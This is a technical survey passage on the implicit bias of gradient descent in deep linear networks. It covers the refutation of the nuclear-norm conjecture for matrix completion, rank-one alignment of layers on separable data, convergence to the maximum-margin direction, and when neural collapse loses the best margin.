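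A random start with independent, symmetrically distributed entries has a positive determinant with probability 1/2, because reversing the sign of one row reverses the sign of the determinant. Shrinking the weights does not change this probability. If the determinant starts negative, the argument gives no lower bound on a. The theorem also assumes that the loss reaches zero in the limit, which Razin and Cohen prove only for two layers starting at a multiple of the identity, with a factor of at most 1.

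In their experiments, gradient descent drove the loss toward zero, and the hidden entry grew as the loss fell. The entry at first followed the same curve in every run, but in some runs it later left the curve and grew more slowly. The growth lasted much longer with three or more layers than with two. Part of the explanation is that finite steps disturb the balance between layers. When the theorem is extended to slightly unbalanced weights, a comparable guarantee requires an exponentially smaller imbalance at L = 2 than at L ≥ 3.

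A similar result holds when the visible diagonal entry is a small positive number ε instead of zero. The same determinant argument then implies that a is at least 1/ε in the limit. The norms stay finite, but a small enough ε makes any chosen norm as far above its minimum as desired.

Razin and Cohen acknowledge that this does not formally refute the 2017 conjecture, which applies only when the flow converges to a matrix that fits the data. The flow has no such limit when ε = 0 and the starting determinant is positive.

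### A formal refutation

Li and colleagues refuted the conjecture with a problem in which the limit exists. They posed it for a 4 by 4 symmetric matrix, but it is equivalent to using two layers to complete a 2 by 2 matrix with rows (1, R) and (R, ?), where R > 1. Filling in 1 gives the smallest nuclear norm, 2R. Filling in R² gives a rank-1 matrix with nuclear norm R² + 1. For R = 100, these norms are 200 and 10,001.

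The proof uses greedy low-rank learning, which raises the rank by one whenever it can no longer improve the fit at the current rank. The first round fits a single column (x, y) to the conditions x² = 1 and xy = R. The loss has only three stationary points, (0, 0), (1, R) and (−1, −R). It starts below its value at (0, 0) and cannot rise, so the round ends at one of the other two, and both give R² for the missing entry. This matrix fits the data exactly, so by the theorem for the first round, gradient flow also converges to it as the initial weights tend to zero. The only exceptions are initializations with no component along the leading direction, so the result no longer needs the condition on the sign of the determinant.

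The refutation applies in the limit of vanishing initial weights, and training from finite weights can be very far from that limit. In two-layer networks, the part of the solution outside rank 1 scales as a power of α, with an exponent that depends on the gap between the two largest eigenvalues of −G at zero. For R = 100 the exponent is about 0.01, so reducing that part tenfold would require an α about 10^100 times smaller. For R = 2 the exponent is 0.39 and α would need to be only about 360 times smaller, but the two nuclear norms, 4 and 5, are close together. Experiments at ordinary initialization scales could therefore appear to support the conjecture even though it is false.

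### The gap between gradient flow and representation cost

Setting R = 100 in Li and colleagues' example and dividing the matrix by 100 gives off-diagonal entries of 1 and one visible diagonal entry of 0.01. This is the completion problem used earlier to show how the rank of the solution under weak weight decay depends on depth. The table compares the fit with the lowest representation cost to the result of gradient flow started from a vanishing multiple of the identity. The last row assumes that the flow fits the data.

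| Visible entries | Depth L | Result of gradient flow | Its cost | Cheapest fit | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal 1 and 1 | 3 | Identity, rank 2 | 6.00 | All ones, rank 1 | 4.76 |
| Off-diagonal 1 and 1, diagonal 0.01 | 2 | 100 filled in, rank 1 | 200.02 | Small value filled in, rank 2 | 4.00 |
| Off-diagonal 1 and 1, diagonal 0.01 | 3 | At least 100 filled in | At least 64.64 | Small value filled in, rank 2 | 6.00 |

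Under the square loss, unregularized gradient flow can thus reach a matrix with a much higher representation cost than necessary. The flow ends at a higher rank than weight decay selects in the first row and at a lower rank in the second.

Because the flow keeps the weights balanced, the extra representation cost comes entirely from which A it reaches, not from an inefficient division of A among the layers. A formula for R_L(A) therefore does not predict the result of unregularized training on the square loss. Training is more closely connected to small weight norms when the loss has an exponential tail.

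### Rank minimization as a description

Razin and Cohen suggest that interpreting gradient flow as minimizing rank may be more useful than interpreting it as minimizing a norm. They found a similar tendency when they completed tensors of order three or four by training sums of outer products of vectors, a model equivalent to a certain nonlinear network. From small starting weights, gradient descent tended to find tensors of low rank, which are sums of few outer products.

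However, gradient flow does not always minimize rank. Suppose a 2 by 2 matrix has visible diagonal entries 2 and 1 and hidden off-diagonal entries. Setting both hidden entries to √2 gives a rank-1 solution. The measurement matrices commute, so a symmetric two-layer flow has the form X = e^S X(0) e^S with S diagonal. This flow rescales rows and columns, leaving the correlation x_12/√(x_11 x_22) unchanged. If X(0) is positive definite, the correlation lies strictly between −1 and 1, so the final matrix has rank 2 however small X(0) is.

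Greedy low-rank learning also ends at rank 2 here. Its first column lies along the first axis and fits only the entry 2, and its second column fits the entry 1. The procedure raises the rank whenever it reaches a stationary point that does not fit the data, even if a better matrix of the same rank exists. Finding the lowest-rank fit is computationally hard in the worst case, so Razin and Cohen describe gradient descent as a local search for low rank. Li and colleagues' account is more precise because it specifies a path, but it does not identify a quantity that the final matrix minimizes.

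Razin and Cohen's divergence theorem rules out norms and quasi-norms as the quantity gradient flow minimizes, but it does not rule out every function of the singular values. *Combining Explicit and Implicit Regularization for Efficient Learning in Deep Networks* (Zhao, 2023) penalized the nuclear norm divided by the Frobenius norm, which does not change when the matrix is rescaled. In Razin and Cohen's problem, this ratio falls from 1.41 at a = 0 to 1.01 at a = 10, so penalizing it pushes a in the same direction as gradient flow does.

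Zhao tested the penalty on 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5. Without the penalty, gradient descent recovered the rank only in networks with more than two layers. A single matrix trained with the penalty matched the deep networks, but only under Adam, which rescales each weight's step using recent gradients, and to some extent under its close variants. Penalizing the ratio can therefore substitute for depth in some training procedures, but the ratio does not characterize what gradient flow minimizes.

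### Recovery under stronger conditions

Positive results exist when the measurements satisfy a restricted isometry property, meaning that the sum of squared measurements of any low-rank matrix is close to its squared Frobenius norm. Two different low-rank matrices then cannot produce the same data. Li, Ma and Zhang proved in 2018 that, under this condition, gradient descent on a two-layer factorization recovers a low-rank matrix from small starting weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the field as having recovery theorems under restricted isometry and a nuclear-norm conjecture that is false in general.

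These theorems do not show whether gradient flow minimizes the norm or the rank, because under sufficiently strong restricted isometry the low-rank target is also the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. Razin and Cohen therefore count the 2018 result as confirming the conjecture in a special case. They note that in a related case only one matrix without negative eigenvalues fits the data, so the conjecture holds trivially.

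Matrix completion does not have the restricted isometry property, because a rank-1 matrix whose only nonzero entry is hidden has measurements that are all zero. For factorized training more generally, *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) notes that many theorems on learning one component at a time need very restrictive starting conditions. Even the most general analyses of the training path do not establish how small random starting weights must be, or when to stop training to obtain an approximation of a chosen rank.

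## Separable data and exponential-tailed losses: why every layer tends to rank one

On separable data with an exponential or logistic loss, the layers keep growing throughout training, whereas under the square loss they stop once the network fits the data. When the network has a single output, this growth drives every layer, divided by its norm, toward a matrix of rank 1. The effect concerns only the layers, since the end-to-end matrix is a single row and so always has rank at most 1.

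### The setting and the theorem

Ji and Telgarsky consider n examples x_i of length at most 1, with labels y_i of +1 or −1 that some linear classifier predicts correctly. Let z_i = y_i x_i, and write the end-to-end matrix as a vector a. The margin of example i is then a·z_i, and the training loss is the average of φ(a·z_i). The function φ must be continuously differentiable and strictly decreasing, approaching zero as the margin goes to +∞ and growing without bound as it goes to −∞. The exponential and logistic losses meet these conditions, but the rank-one result does not need an exponential tail.

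The starting weights must have a nonzero gradient and a loss no larger than φ(0), the loss of the zero predictor. Setting W_1 to zero and choosing any other layers with a nonzero product satisfies both conditions. Random weights often violate the second. If φ is convex, the losses of the predictors a and −a average at least φ(0), so at most one of them can be below φ(0). A random start whose distribution is unchanged by flipping the last layer's sign therefore begins below φ(0) at most half the time.

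If the loss starts above φ(0), it may still fall below φ(0) later, and the theorem then applies from that moment. But it may also stay above φ(0) forever. Suppose two 1 by 1 layers start at W_1 = 1 and W_2 = −1, with exponential loss and the single example z = 1. By symmetry, W_1 = −W_2 at all later times, so the product never becomes positive. Both weights shrink toward zero, and the loss falls from 2.72 toward φ(0) = 1 without going below it.

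If the starting conditions hold, gradient flow has three properties:

- The training loss tends to zero and the norm of every layer tends to infinity.
- Each normalized layer W_k/‖W_k‖ approaches u_k v_k^T, where u_k and v_k are the layer's leading output and input directions.
- Adjacent layers align, meaning that |v_(k+1)·u_k| tends to 1.

In Ji and Telgarsky's experiments on synthetic data, a four-layer network and a one-layer network converged to the same classifier, while the ratio of the largest singular value to the Frobenius norm rose toward 1 in every layer of the deeper network. In a three-layer network trained on two separate circles of points, each layer flattened the data further toward a line. Ji and Telgarsky also found a weaker form of the effect in the dense layers of AlexNet, a nonlinear image classifier.

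### Why growth forces rank one

The proof begins by showing that the flow leaves every bounded set of weights. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to a. The gradient for the first layer has norm ‖W_L ⋯ W_2‖·‖g‖. While all the layers have norm at most R, the margins are at most R^L in size, so the slope of φ stays away from zero. Because the data are separable, the examples' contributions to g cannot cancel, so g stays away from zero too. The first layer's gradient could then be small only if W_L ⋯ W_2 were small, which would make a small and put the loss close to φ(0). This cannot happen after the start, because the loss immediately drops below φ(0) and never rises. Inside the bounded set, the loss therefore falls at a rate above some positive constant. Since the total fall cannot exceed the initial loss, the flow can spend only a finite time there.

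For each pair of adjacent layers, the conservation law for gradient flow keeps the matrix M_k = W_k W_k^T − W_(k+1)^T W_(k+1) constant. It also keeps the difference between the layers' squared norms constant, so if one layer grows without limit, all of them do.

The next step bounds how much of each layer can lie outside its leading direction. Let σ_k be the largest singular value of W_k, and define the layer's excess as

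e_k = ‖W_k‖² − σ_k².

This is the sum of the other squared singular values, and it is zero exactly when the layer has rank at most 1. The last layer is a row vector, so e_L = 0. The conservation law carries this fact back through the network. Let v be the leading input direction of layer k + 1. Then

σ_k² ≥ ‖W_k^T v‖² = ‖W_(k+1) v‖² + v^T M_k v ≥ σ_(k+1)² − ‖M_k‖_2,

where ‖M_k‖_2 is the largest singular value of M_k. Subtracting this from the conservation law for the squared norms gives

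e_k ≤ e_(k+1) + ‖W_k(0)‖² − ‖W_(k+1)(0)‖² + ‖M_k‖_2.

Adding these inequalities from layer k up to the last layer yields e_k ≤ D for every layer, with

D = max_k ‖W_k(0)‖² − ‖W_L(0)‖² + ‖M_1‖_2 + ⋯ + ‖M_(L−1)‖_2.

D depends only on the starting weights. The share of a layer's squared norm outside its leading direction is at most D/‖W_k‖², which tends to zero as ‖W_k‖ grows.

Alignment follows from a similar comparison. By the conservation law, layer k + 1 must stretch the direction u_k almost as much as layer k stretches v_k. But layer k + 1 can stretch vectors perpendicular to its own leading input direction by at most √D. Once the layers are large, u_k must therefore lie close to v_(k+1) or its negative. Ji and Telgarsky show that (v_(k+1)·u_k)² falls short of 1 by at most

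(D + ‖W_k(0)‖_2² + ‖W_(k+1)(0)‖_2²) / σ_(k+1)².

Alignment also completes the proof that the loss tends to zero. Large layers can have a small product if they cancel one another, but large aligned layers have a large product. If the loss stayed above some positive level, g would stay bounded away from zero and the first layer's gradient would be large. The loss would then keep falling at a rate above a positive constant, which is impossible because the loss cannot be negative. Since no finite weights have zero loss, every layer's norm tends to infinity.

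This growth makes the other directions in a layer relatively small but does not remove them. Consider two layers, the single example z = (1, 0), and starting weights W_2 = (1, 0) and W_1 equal to the identity. The second row of W_1 multiplies only the second coordinate of z, which is zero, and W_2 gives that row's output zero weight, so gradient flow never changes the row. Training therefore gives W_2 = (s, 0) and a diagonal W_1 with entries s and 1, where s grows without limit. W_1 keeps rank 2 and an excess of exactly 1, half of the bound D = 2, but the excess as a share of the squared Frobenius norm, 1/(s² + 1), tends to zero. Weight decay would instead shrink the second row.

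### How far training must go

The bound guarantees that 99 percent of a layer's squared norm lies in one direction once the total reaches 100D. If D = 1, the layer needs a squared norm of 100. Suppose L = 3, every layer has this squared norm, and a unit-length predictor can separate the data with margin 1. With aligned layers, the end-to-end vector has length about 10³, so the loss is near e^(−1000). If D = 0.01, a squared norm of 1 suffices, and the loss is about e^(−1), or 0.37.

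The table gives the approximate exponential loss at which the guarantee reaches 99 percent, under the same assumptions.

| D | Squared norm needed per layer | Loss at L = 2 | Loss at L = 3 | Loss at L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | e^(−100) | e^(−1000) | e^(−10,000) |
| 0.1 | 10 | e^(−10) | e^(−32) | e^(−100) |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If the best unit-length predictor has a margin γ below 1, the exponents are multiplied by γ. With γ = 0.1, D = 1 and L = 3, the loss would still have to fall to about e^(−100).

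For D above 0.01, greater depth makes the guarantee harder to reach. A deeper network can produce large outputs with less growth in each layer, so at a given small loss its layers have smaller norms and D is a larger share of each squared norm. Depth therefore does not strengthen the rank-one effect, which already occurs with two layers.

The starting weights matter far more. Consider a three-layer network with 100 inputs and hidden widths of 100. If the weights start with variance 1/100, a common scaling, the first two layers have squared norms of about 100 and the last has about 1. D is then at least about 99, and the guarantee requires squared norms near 10,000. With a starting standard deviation of 0.001, as in the completion experiments of Arora and colleagues, D is about 0.01.

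At such small scales, each hidden layer can start with many singular values of similar size and still become nearly rank 1 by the time the loss has fallen appreciably. This agrees with the result of Jacot and colleagues that, as the initial weights approach zero, the flow leaves the origin along a path on which every layer has rank 1.

With exactly balanced weights, D = 0, and every layer has the same nonzero singular values as the last one. Every layer therefore already has rank 1 at initialization, and training only preserves this.

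### The maximum-margin direction

The rank-one theorem does not identify the predictor that the network learns. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for a one-layer linear network, gradient descent on an exponential-tailed loss converges in direction to the unit vector ū with the largest margin, which is the solution of a support vector machine without an intercept.

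Because the loss has an exponential tail, an example whose margin is larger by 10 contributes only e^(−10) times as much to the gradient. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margin, called support vectors, dominate every step. The weights end up pointing along a combination of support vectors with nonnegative coefficients. Together with the margin constraints, this is the optimality condition for the largest margin, and it is sufficient because the one-layer problem is convex.

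For example, let z_1 = (0.6, 0.8) and z_2 = (0.6, −0.8). The maximum-margin direction is ū = (1, 0), with margin 0.6. If the predictor's second coordinate is 5, the two margins differ by 8, so z_2 has about 3,000 times the exponential loss of z_1. Gradient descent then lowers the second coordinate.

Ji and Telgarsky extend this argument to deep networks with exponential or logistic loss. They assume that the support vectors span the input space, or at least the same space as the whole data set. For almost all such data, every direction perpendicular to ū has a positive inner product with some support vector. Each unit vector perpendicular to ū has a largest inner product with the support vectors, and α is the minimum of this largest value over all such unit vectors. In the example, α = 0.8.

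When the component of the end-to-end vector a perpendicular to ū is longer than (1 + ln n)/α, training on the exponential loss cannot increase the perpendicular component of the first layer's rows. This threshold is about 2.1 in the example. Suppose that late in training the perpendicular component still makes up a fixed share of W_1. Because the layers are large and aligned, the perpendicular component of a is then above the threshold. The perpendicular component of W_1 stops growing while W_1 as a whole keeps growing, so its share must fall. The same argument applies to any fixed share, however small, so the share tends to zero. The first layer's input direction and the direction of a therefore both approach the line through ū.

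The spanning assumption is restrictive, since spanning a 100-dimensional input space takes at least 100 support vectors. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) removed this assumption in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*. They proved that the vector of all weights, divided by its norm, traces a path of finite length and so converges to a direction. The theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L. These include linear and ReLU networks without biases or skip connections.

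Directional convergence can fail for general homogeneous functions. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, give a smooth example in which the weights grow while their direction circles forever. The 2020 theorem rules out such cases with a technical condition that limits oscillation, which all the usual layer types satisfy. Many earlier papers had assumed directional convergence, and *Watch Your Step*, discussed below, lists a 2026 paper that still does.

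For networks that are smooth in their weights, Ji and Telgarsky's 2020 paper also proves that the weights and the negative gradient converge to the same direction. This gives a shorter explanation of the rank-one result. With one output, the gradient for layer k is

(W_L ⋯ W_(k+1))^T g^T (W_(k−1) ⋯ W_1)^T.

The first factor is a column and the rest is a row, so the gradient has rank at most 1 throughout training. If the weights end up parallel to the gradient, every layer has rank 1 in the limit. With several outputs, the first factor can have more than one column, so the argument no longer applies.

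The 2020 theorem requires the sum of the losses, rather than their average, to start below φ(0), which means the network already classifies every example correctly. For linear networks, the 2018 theorem shows that the loss tends to zero under the weaker condition on the average loss, so the sum eventually falls below φ(0) and the 2020 theorem applies. Together, the two papers prove convergence to the maximum-margin direction without any assumption on the support vectors.

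### Gradient descent with finite steps

Finite steps break the conservation law slightly, and large ones can also increase the loss. Ji and Telgarsky's 2018 paper handles both problems for the logistic loss by shrinking the steps as the layers grow. If R exceeds the norm of every layer by at least 1, their rule for the logistic loss amounts to a step size of at most

1 / (2.5 L² R^(2L−2)).

At L = 3 this is never more than 0.044, and when the layers have norm 10 it is about 0.000003.

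The excess of each layer then stays below D + 2ℓ_0, where ℓ_0 is the initial loss. Since 2ℓ_0 is fixed, unlimited growth of the weights still forces each layer toward rank 1. But with small starting weights, ℓ_0 is about 0.69, so the bound is about 1.4 however small D is. Taken at face value, this would remove the advantage of starting with small weights.

However, the added term is larger than necessary, because the proof uses only the fact that each step size is at most 1. If no step size exceeds η, the same calculation gives D + 2ηℓ_0. With the step-size limit of 0.044 at L = 3, the added term is about 0.06 instead of 1.4. Small starting weights therefore still help if the steps are also small.

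The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it requires step sizes that shrink far too fast for practical use. Lyu and Li allow a small constant step size for models that are smooth in their weights, including linear networks. The step size can even grow in inverse proportion to the loss, up to logarithmic factors, because the curvature of an exponential-tailed loss falls along with the loss.

### The margin problem over weights

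Since the network's output scales as the L-th power of its weights, a fair comparison of margins must account for the size of the weights. Let ρ² be the sum of all squared weights. The normalized margin is the smallest margin over the data divided by ρ^L, and it depends only on the direction of the weights. Rescaling the weights so that their smallest margin is 1 gives them a sum of squares equal to the normalized margin raised to the power −2/L. The largest normalized margin therefore belongs to the solution of

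minimize ‖W_1‖² + ⋯ + ‖W_L‖² subject to y_i W_L ⋯ W_1 x_i ≥ 1 for every i.

The constraints depend only on the end-to-end matrix A, so the two-stage argument for weight decay applies here too and gives the equivalent problem

minimize R_L(A) subject to y_i A x_i ≥ 1 for every i.

Gunasekar and colleagues state this equivalence for any network whose end-to-end map is a homogeneous polynomial in its weights. It connects unregularized training to representation cost, which the square loss does not do in general. For a fully connected network with one output, the solution at any depth is the shortest vector with margin at least 1 on every example. That vector is ū/γ, where ū is the unit-length predictor with the largest margin and γ is that margin. Its representation cost is Lγ^(−2/L). In the example with γ = 0.6, the representation cost is 3.33 at L = 2 and 4.22 at L = 3.

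The two problems have the same global solutions, but a stationary point of the weight problem can have an end-to-end vector that is not stationary in the other problem. Gunasekar and colleagues therefore analyse convolutional linear networks in terms of the end-to-end vector. Under their convergence assumptions, a two-layer network minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the predictor's Fourier coefficients, subject to the margin constraints. With three or more layers, the corresponding problem is nonconvex, and they prove only that the limit is a stationary point.

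### Why the normalized margin rises

Lyu and Li show that once any homogeneous network reaches a low enough loss, training approaches the first-order conditions of the weight problem. The key step is that a smoothed version of the normalized margin never falls. For the exponential loss, this smoothed margin is ln(1/ℓ)/ρ^L, where ℓ is the sum of the losses e^(−m_i) and m_i is the margin of example i. It differs from the exact normalized margin by at most ln n/ρ^L, which vanishes as the weights grow.

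Suppose that ℓ is below 1. No single loss exceeds the total, so every m_i is at least ln(1/ℓ). Homogeneity implies that the inner product of the weights with the gradient of m_i is L m_i. Half the rate of growth of ρ² is therefore

q = L Σ m_i e^(−m_i) ≥ Lℓ ln(1/ℓ).

Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights. This is at least (q/ρ)², the contribution from movement directly away from the origin. Combining the two bounds gives

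d/dt [ln ln(1/ℓ)] = (−dℓ/dt) / (ℓ ln(1/ℓ)) ≥ Lq/ρ² = d/dt [ln ρ^L].

So ln(1/ℓ) grows at least as fast, in relative terms, as ρ^L, and their ratio cannot fall.

Any change in the direction of the weights makes the loss fall faster than this bound requires, so it strictly raises the smoothed margin. Because the smoothed margin has a finite upper limit, there must be arbitrarily late times when the direction changes very little relative to the growth of the weights. At those times the weights are nearly parallel to the negative gradient, which is a combination of the margin gradients with positive coefficients, dominated by the examples with the smallest margins.

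In the limit, suitably rescaled weights θ satisfy

θ = Σ λ_i ∇m_i(θ), with λ_i ≥ 0, and λ_i = 0 unless m_i = 1.

These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, and a point that satisfies them along with the margin constraints is a KKT point. Lyu and Li prove that every limit point of the direction is a KKT point, and by the 2020 theorem there is only one limit point. The combined theorem remains a standard starting point for work on nonlinear networks. For example, *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) uses it for two-layer ReLU networks.

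### When a KKT point is a global optimum

Every global optimum of the margin problem is a KKT point, but a KKT point may not be even a local optimum, because the constraints are nonconvex in the weights. In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) determine which architectures avoid this problem. They prove that for fully connected linear networks of any depth with one output, gradient flow converges in direction to a global optimum if it reaches a loss low enough to ensure that every example is classified correctly.

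The proof combines the results above. In the limit, every layer has rank 1, adjacent layers align, and the product points along ū. The conserved differences between the layers' squared norms become negligible as the layers grow, so the rescaled layers all have the same norm C. The rescaled product has smallest margin 1, so its length is C^L = 1/γ. The sum of the layers' squared norms is then LC² = Lγ^(−2/L), which is the smallest possible cost.

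The limiting weights therefore have no components that the next layer discards. In the earlier example, where W_2 = (1, 0) and W_1 has rows (1, 1) and (5, −7), the squared weights sum to 77, while the minimum for the same product is 2.83.

Other architectures lack this guarantee. For three examples from Vardi and colleagues, the table compares the cost of the KKT point that gradient flow reaches with the cost of another set of weights that also has margin at least 1.

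| Network | Training inputs, all with label +1 | Cost at the limit of gradient flow | Cost of a better solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal linear, L = 2 | (1, 2) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Diagonal linear, L = 3 | (1, 1) | 3.78 | 3.00 |
| Fully connected ReLU, L = 2 | (1, 0.25) and (−1, 0.25) | 8.00 | 3.88 |

In the two-layer diagonal network, both weights for the second coordinate start at zero and stay there because their gradients are zero, although using that coordinate would allow a smaller weight norm. This initialization is exceptional. For two-layer linear networks without shared weights, Vardi and colleagues prove that the KKT point is a global optimum if every hidden unit has nonzero incoming weights in the limit. That condition is not enough at L = 3. The diagonal network in the table starts with all weights equal to 1 and continues to use both coordinates equally, although concentrating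 on one would make the norm smaller because the penalty is no longer convex.

The ReLU failure occurs whenever one hidden unit with a positive output weight is active on both inputs and the other is active on neither, which has a fixed positive probability under standard random initialization. The inactive unit's weights never change, so the active unit's weights must grow large enough to fit both inputs. As the angle between the inputs approaches 180 degrees, the ratio of the limit's norm to the optimal norm grows without bound.

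A weaker guarantee holds for every linear network in this family, even with missing or shared weights. If all layers but one are fixed, the constraints are linear in the remaining layer and the problem is convex, so each layer of the KKT point is optimal given the others. Any improvement must therefore change at least two layers at once.

### Logarithmic convergence

Training approaches the limit in these theorems very slowly. For a single layer, Soudry and colleagues show that after t steps the weight vector is (ū/γ) ln t plus a remainder, which stays bounded for almost all data sets. The loss falls like 1/t, but the distance between the normalized weight vector and ū falls only like 1/ln t. Halving that distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is one reason why further training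 can improve a classifier whose training loss is already tiny.

Lyu and Li find that in deep networks the loss falls like 1/(t (ln t)^(2−2/L)) and the norm of the weights grows like (ln t)^(1/L). The bound on the share of a layer outside its leading direction, D/‖W_k‖², therefore shrinks like (ln t)^(−2/L). Reducing it tenfold requires multiplying ln t by 10 when L = 2, about 32 when L = 3 and 100 when L = 4. With constant steps and D near 1, no practical run would reach the 99 percent guarantee in a three-layer network.

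Larger steps can remove much of the delay. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, with a step size that increased as the loss fell. The loss dropped below 10^(−800) after 9,000 passes through the data. The normalized margin reached about 0.0012 after 10,000 passes, compared with about 0.00018 with a constant step size of 0.01.

Recent theorems for one-layer logistic regression point the same way:

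- *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that large adaptive steps reach any desired loss within 1/γ² steps, although the loss may rise along the way. With γ = 0.1, that is 100 steps.
- *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) obtains a nearly exponential rate with a step-size rule under which the loss never rises.
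- Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, show that a constant step size of 1/ε reaches loss ε in a number of steps that grows only as a power of ln(1/ε). The power depends on the margin and the rank of the data.

These results bound the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, but they do not change how large the layers of a deep network must be before D becomes negligible. Large steps also introduce error into the conservation law on which D depends, so guaranteeing that the layers are nearly rank one would require a separate bound on that error.

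Other optimizers can change the margin problem. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) analyses two optimizers that transform the gradient before each step, and defines the margin relative to a general norm of the weights rather than the Euclidean norm. The choice of norm matters for rank. If the norm measures each layer only by its largest singular value, for instance, a layer with many equal singular values has the same norm as a rank-one layer with the same largest singular value, so the margin problem no longer penalizes the extra directions. For Adam, *Watch Your Step* (2026) finds that the margin bias also depends on how the learning rate changes during training, with thresholds that depend on L.

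## Several classes: how depth competes with the widest separation

A network that sorts examples into K classes usually has K outputs, called logits, and predicts the class with the largest one. With three or more classes, the layers of a deep linear network cannot all tend to rank 1, because a rank-one map can predict at most two classes. Its logits are always a multiple of one fixed vector u, so it predicts the class of u's largest entry when the multiple is positive and the class of u's smallest entry when it is negative. The end-to-end matrix therefore needs rank at least 2, and so does every layer. How far the rank ends up above 2 depends on the balance between depth, which favors few directions, and separation, which is easier when the classes spread over many.

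### Where the rank-one proof breaks down

The binary proof relies on the last layer having a single row, and therefore no excess, meaning no squared norm outside its leading direction. With K outputs, up to K singular values of the last layer can grow, so the conservation law no longer bounds the excess of the earlier layers.

Adjacent layers, once divided by their norms, still become balanced in the limit, so their nonzero singular values and their singular vectors match. But the balance law does not determine the layers' rank.

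Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues (2020), in *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks*, asked whether alignment can also simplify the training path. They call a network aligned if each layer's output singular vectors are the next layer's input singular vectors. They call alignment an invariant of training if gradient descent from some starting point reaches zero error while the network stays aligned and the hidden layers' singular vectors stay fixed, which leaves only the singular values to track.

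With one output, such a starting point exists for any data set and loss on which gradient descent reaches zero loss. With several outputs, whether one exists depends on the data. Let X and Y have the inputs and targets as their columns. For three or more square layers and the square loss, Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that alignment is an invariant only if some orthonormal matrices U and V make both U^T Y X^T V and V^T X X^T V diagonal. Matrix factorization, where X is the identity, and autoencoding, where Y = X, meet this condition, but most data sets do not. In experiments on 256 linearly separable images of handwritten digits, three-layer networks that started aligned did not stay aligned under either the square loss or cross-entropy.

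This negative result applies to the training path, not its limit, and the property it rules out is stronger than alignment between neighboring layers. Under gradient flow, balanced layers stay aligned with one another on any data, but their shared singular vectors can rotate, so the singular values need not evolve along fixed directions.

### Neural collapse and unconstrained features

Trained classifiers often spread their classes as widely as possible. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this pattern in 2020 and named it neural collapse. It concerns the features, which are the values that the last hidden layer computes for each example. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, summarize it in three properties:

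- All training examples of a class have the same features.
- The average features of the different classes are as far apart as possible.
- The last layer's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's average features.

The widest arrangement is a regular simplex, in which all K vectors have the same length and every pair has cosine −1/(K − 1). The endpoints of the vectors form an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. With ten classes, every pair is about 96 degrees apart. The vectors span K − 1 dimensions, so neural collapse has high rank even though it removes the variation within classes. In deep neural collapse, the same structure extends to earlier layers.

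Theorists usually study collapse in the deep unconstrained features model. This model assumes that the early part of a network is flexible enough to give each training example any features at all, so it treats the features as free parameters. If H is the matrix of features, with one column per example, the logits of the whole training set are

Z = W_L ⋯ W_2 H.

A deep linear network computes this when its inputs are orthogonal unit vectors, one for each example, because each input then picks out one column of the first layer, W_1 = H. The feature matrix therefore counts as a layer here. The papers below don't count it, so the depths given here are one larger than theirs.

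The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. The probabilities are the exponentials of the logits divided by the sum of those exponentials. With two classes, this is the logistic loss of the correct class's logit minus the other. With several classes, the margin of an example is its correct class's logit minus the largest of the others.

### When collapse stops having the best margin

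*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyzes this model without weight decay. Once the total loss falls below ln 2, the network classifies every example correctly, and Lyu and Li's theorem applies. The weights then approach the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem. The global optimum of this problem has the lowest representation cost R_L(Z) among logit matrices with every margin at least 1.

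Take one example per class. At margin 1, collapse has K − 1 singular values equal to 1, so its cost is L(K − 1). For even K, an alternative is to place the classes in pairs at opposite ends of K/2 perpendicular axes. The logit matrix then has only K/2 nonzero singular values, but each must equal 2 to give a margin of 1, so the cost is L(K/2)·2^(2/L). The pairs are cheaper when

2^(2/L) < 2(1 − 1/K).

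This never happens at L = 2. It happens at L = 3 for six or more classes and at L ≥ 4 for four or more, so collapse is not the best-margin solution in those cases. Garrod and colleagues cover odd K by giving the leftover class its own axis. Extra examples per class multiply both costs by the same factor.

Collapse nevertheless remains a local optimum. All its margin constraints hold with equality, and nearly every small change that satisfies them raises the cost at first order. The exception is adding the same number to all the logits of an example, which leaves the margins unchanged. This also raises the cost, because it either creates a new singular value, whose cost rises from zero with infinite slope when L ≥ 3, or enlarges the existing ones. Gradient flow can thus end at collapse even when another solution has a better margin. For two-matrix networks, however, Wenlong Ji and colleagues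 proved in 2022 that collapse is the only global optimum and that all other critical points are saddles.

### Why low-rank factors keep more of their norm

Suppose every matrix has Frobenius norm 1 and r equal nonzero singular values, so each is 1/√r. If the matrices are aligned, the product of L of them has nonzero singular values r^(−L/2) and Frobenius norm r^(−(L−1)/2). Each additional layer divides the logits by √r. With ten classes, collapse has rank nine, so the logits shrink by a factor of 3 per layer, compared with 1.41 for a rank-two arrangement.

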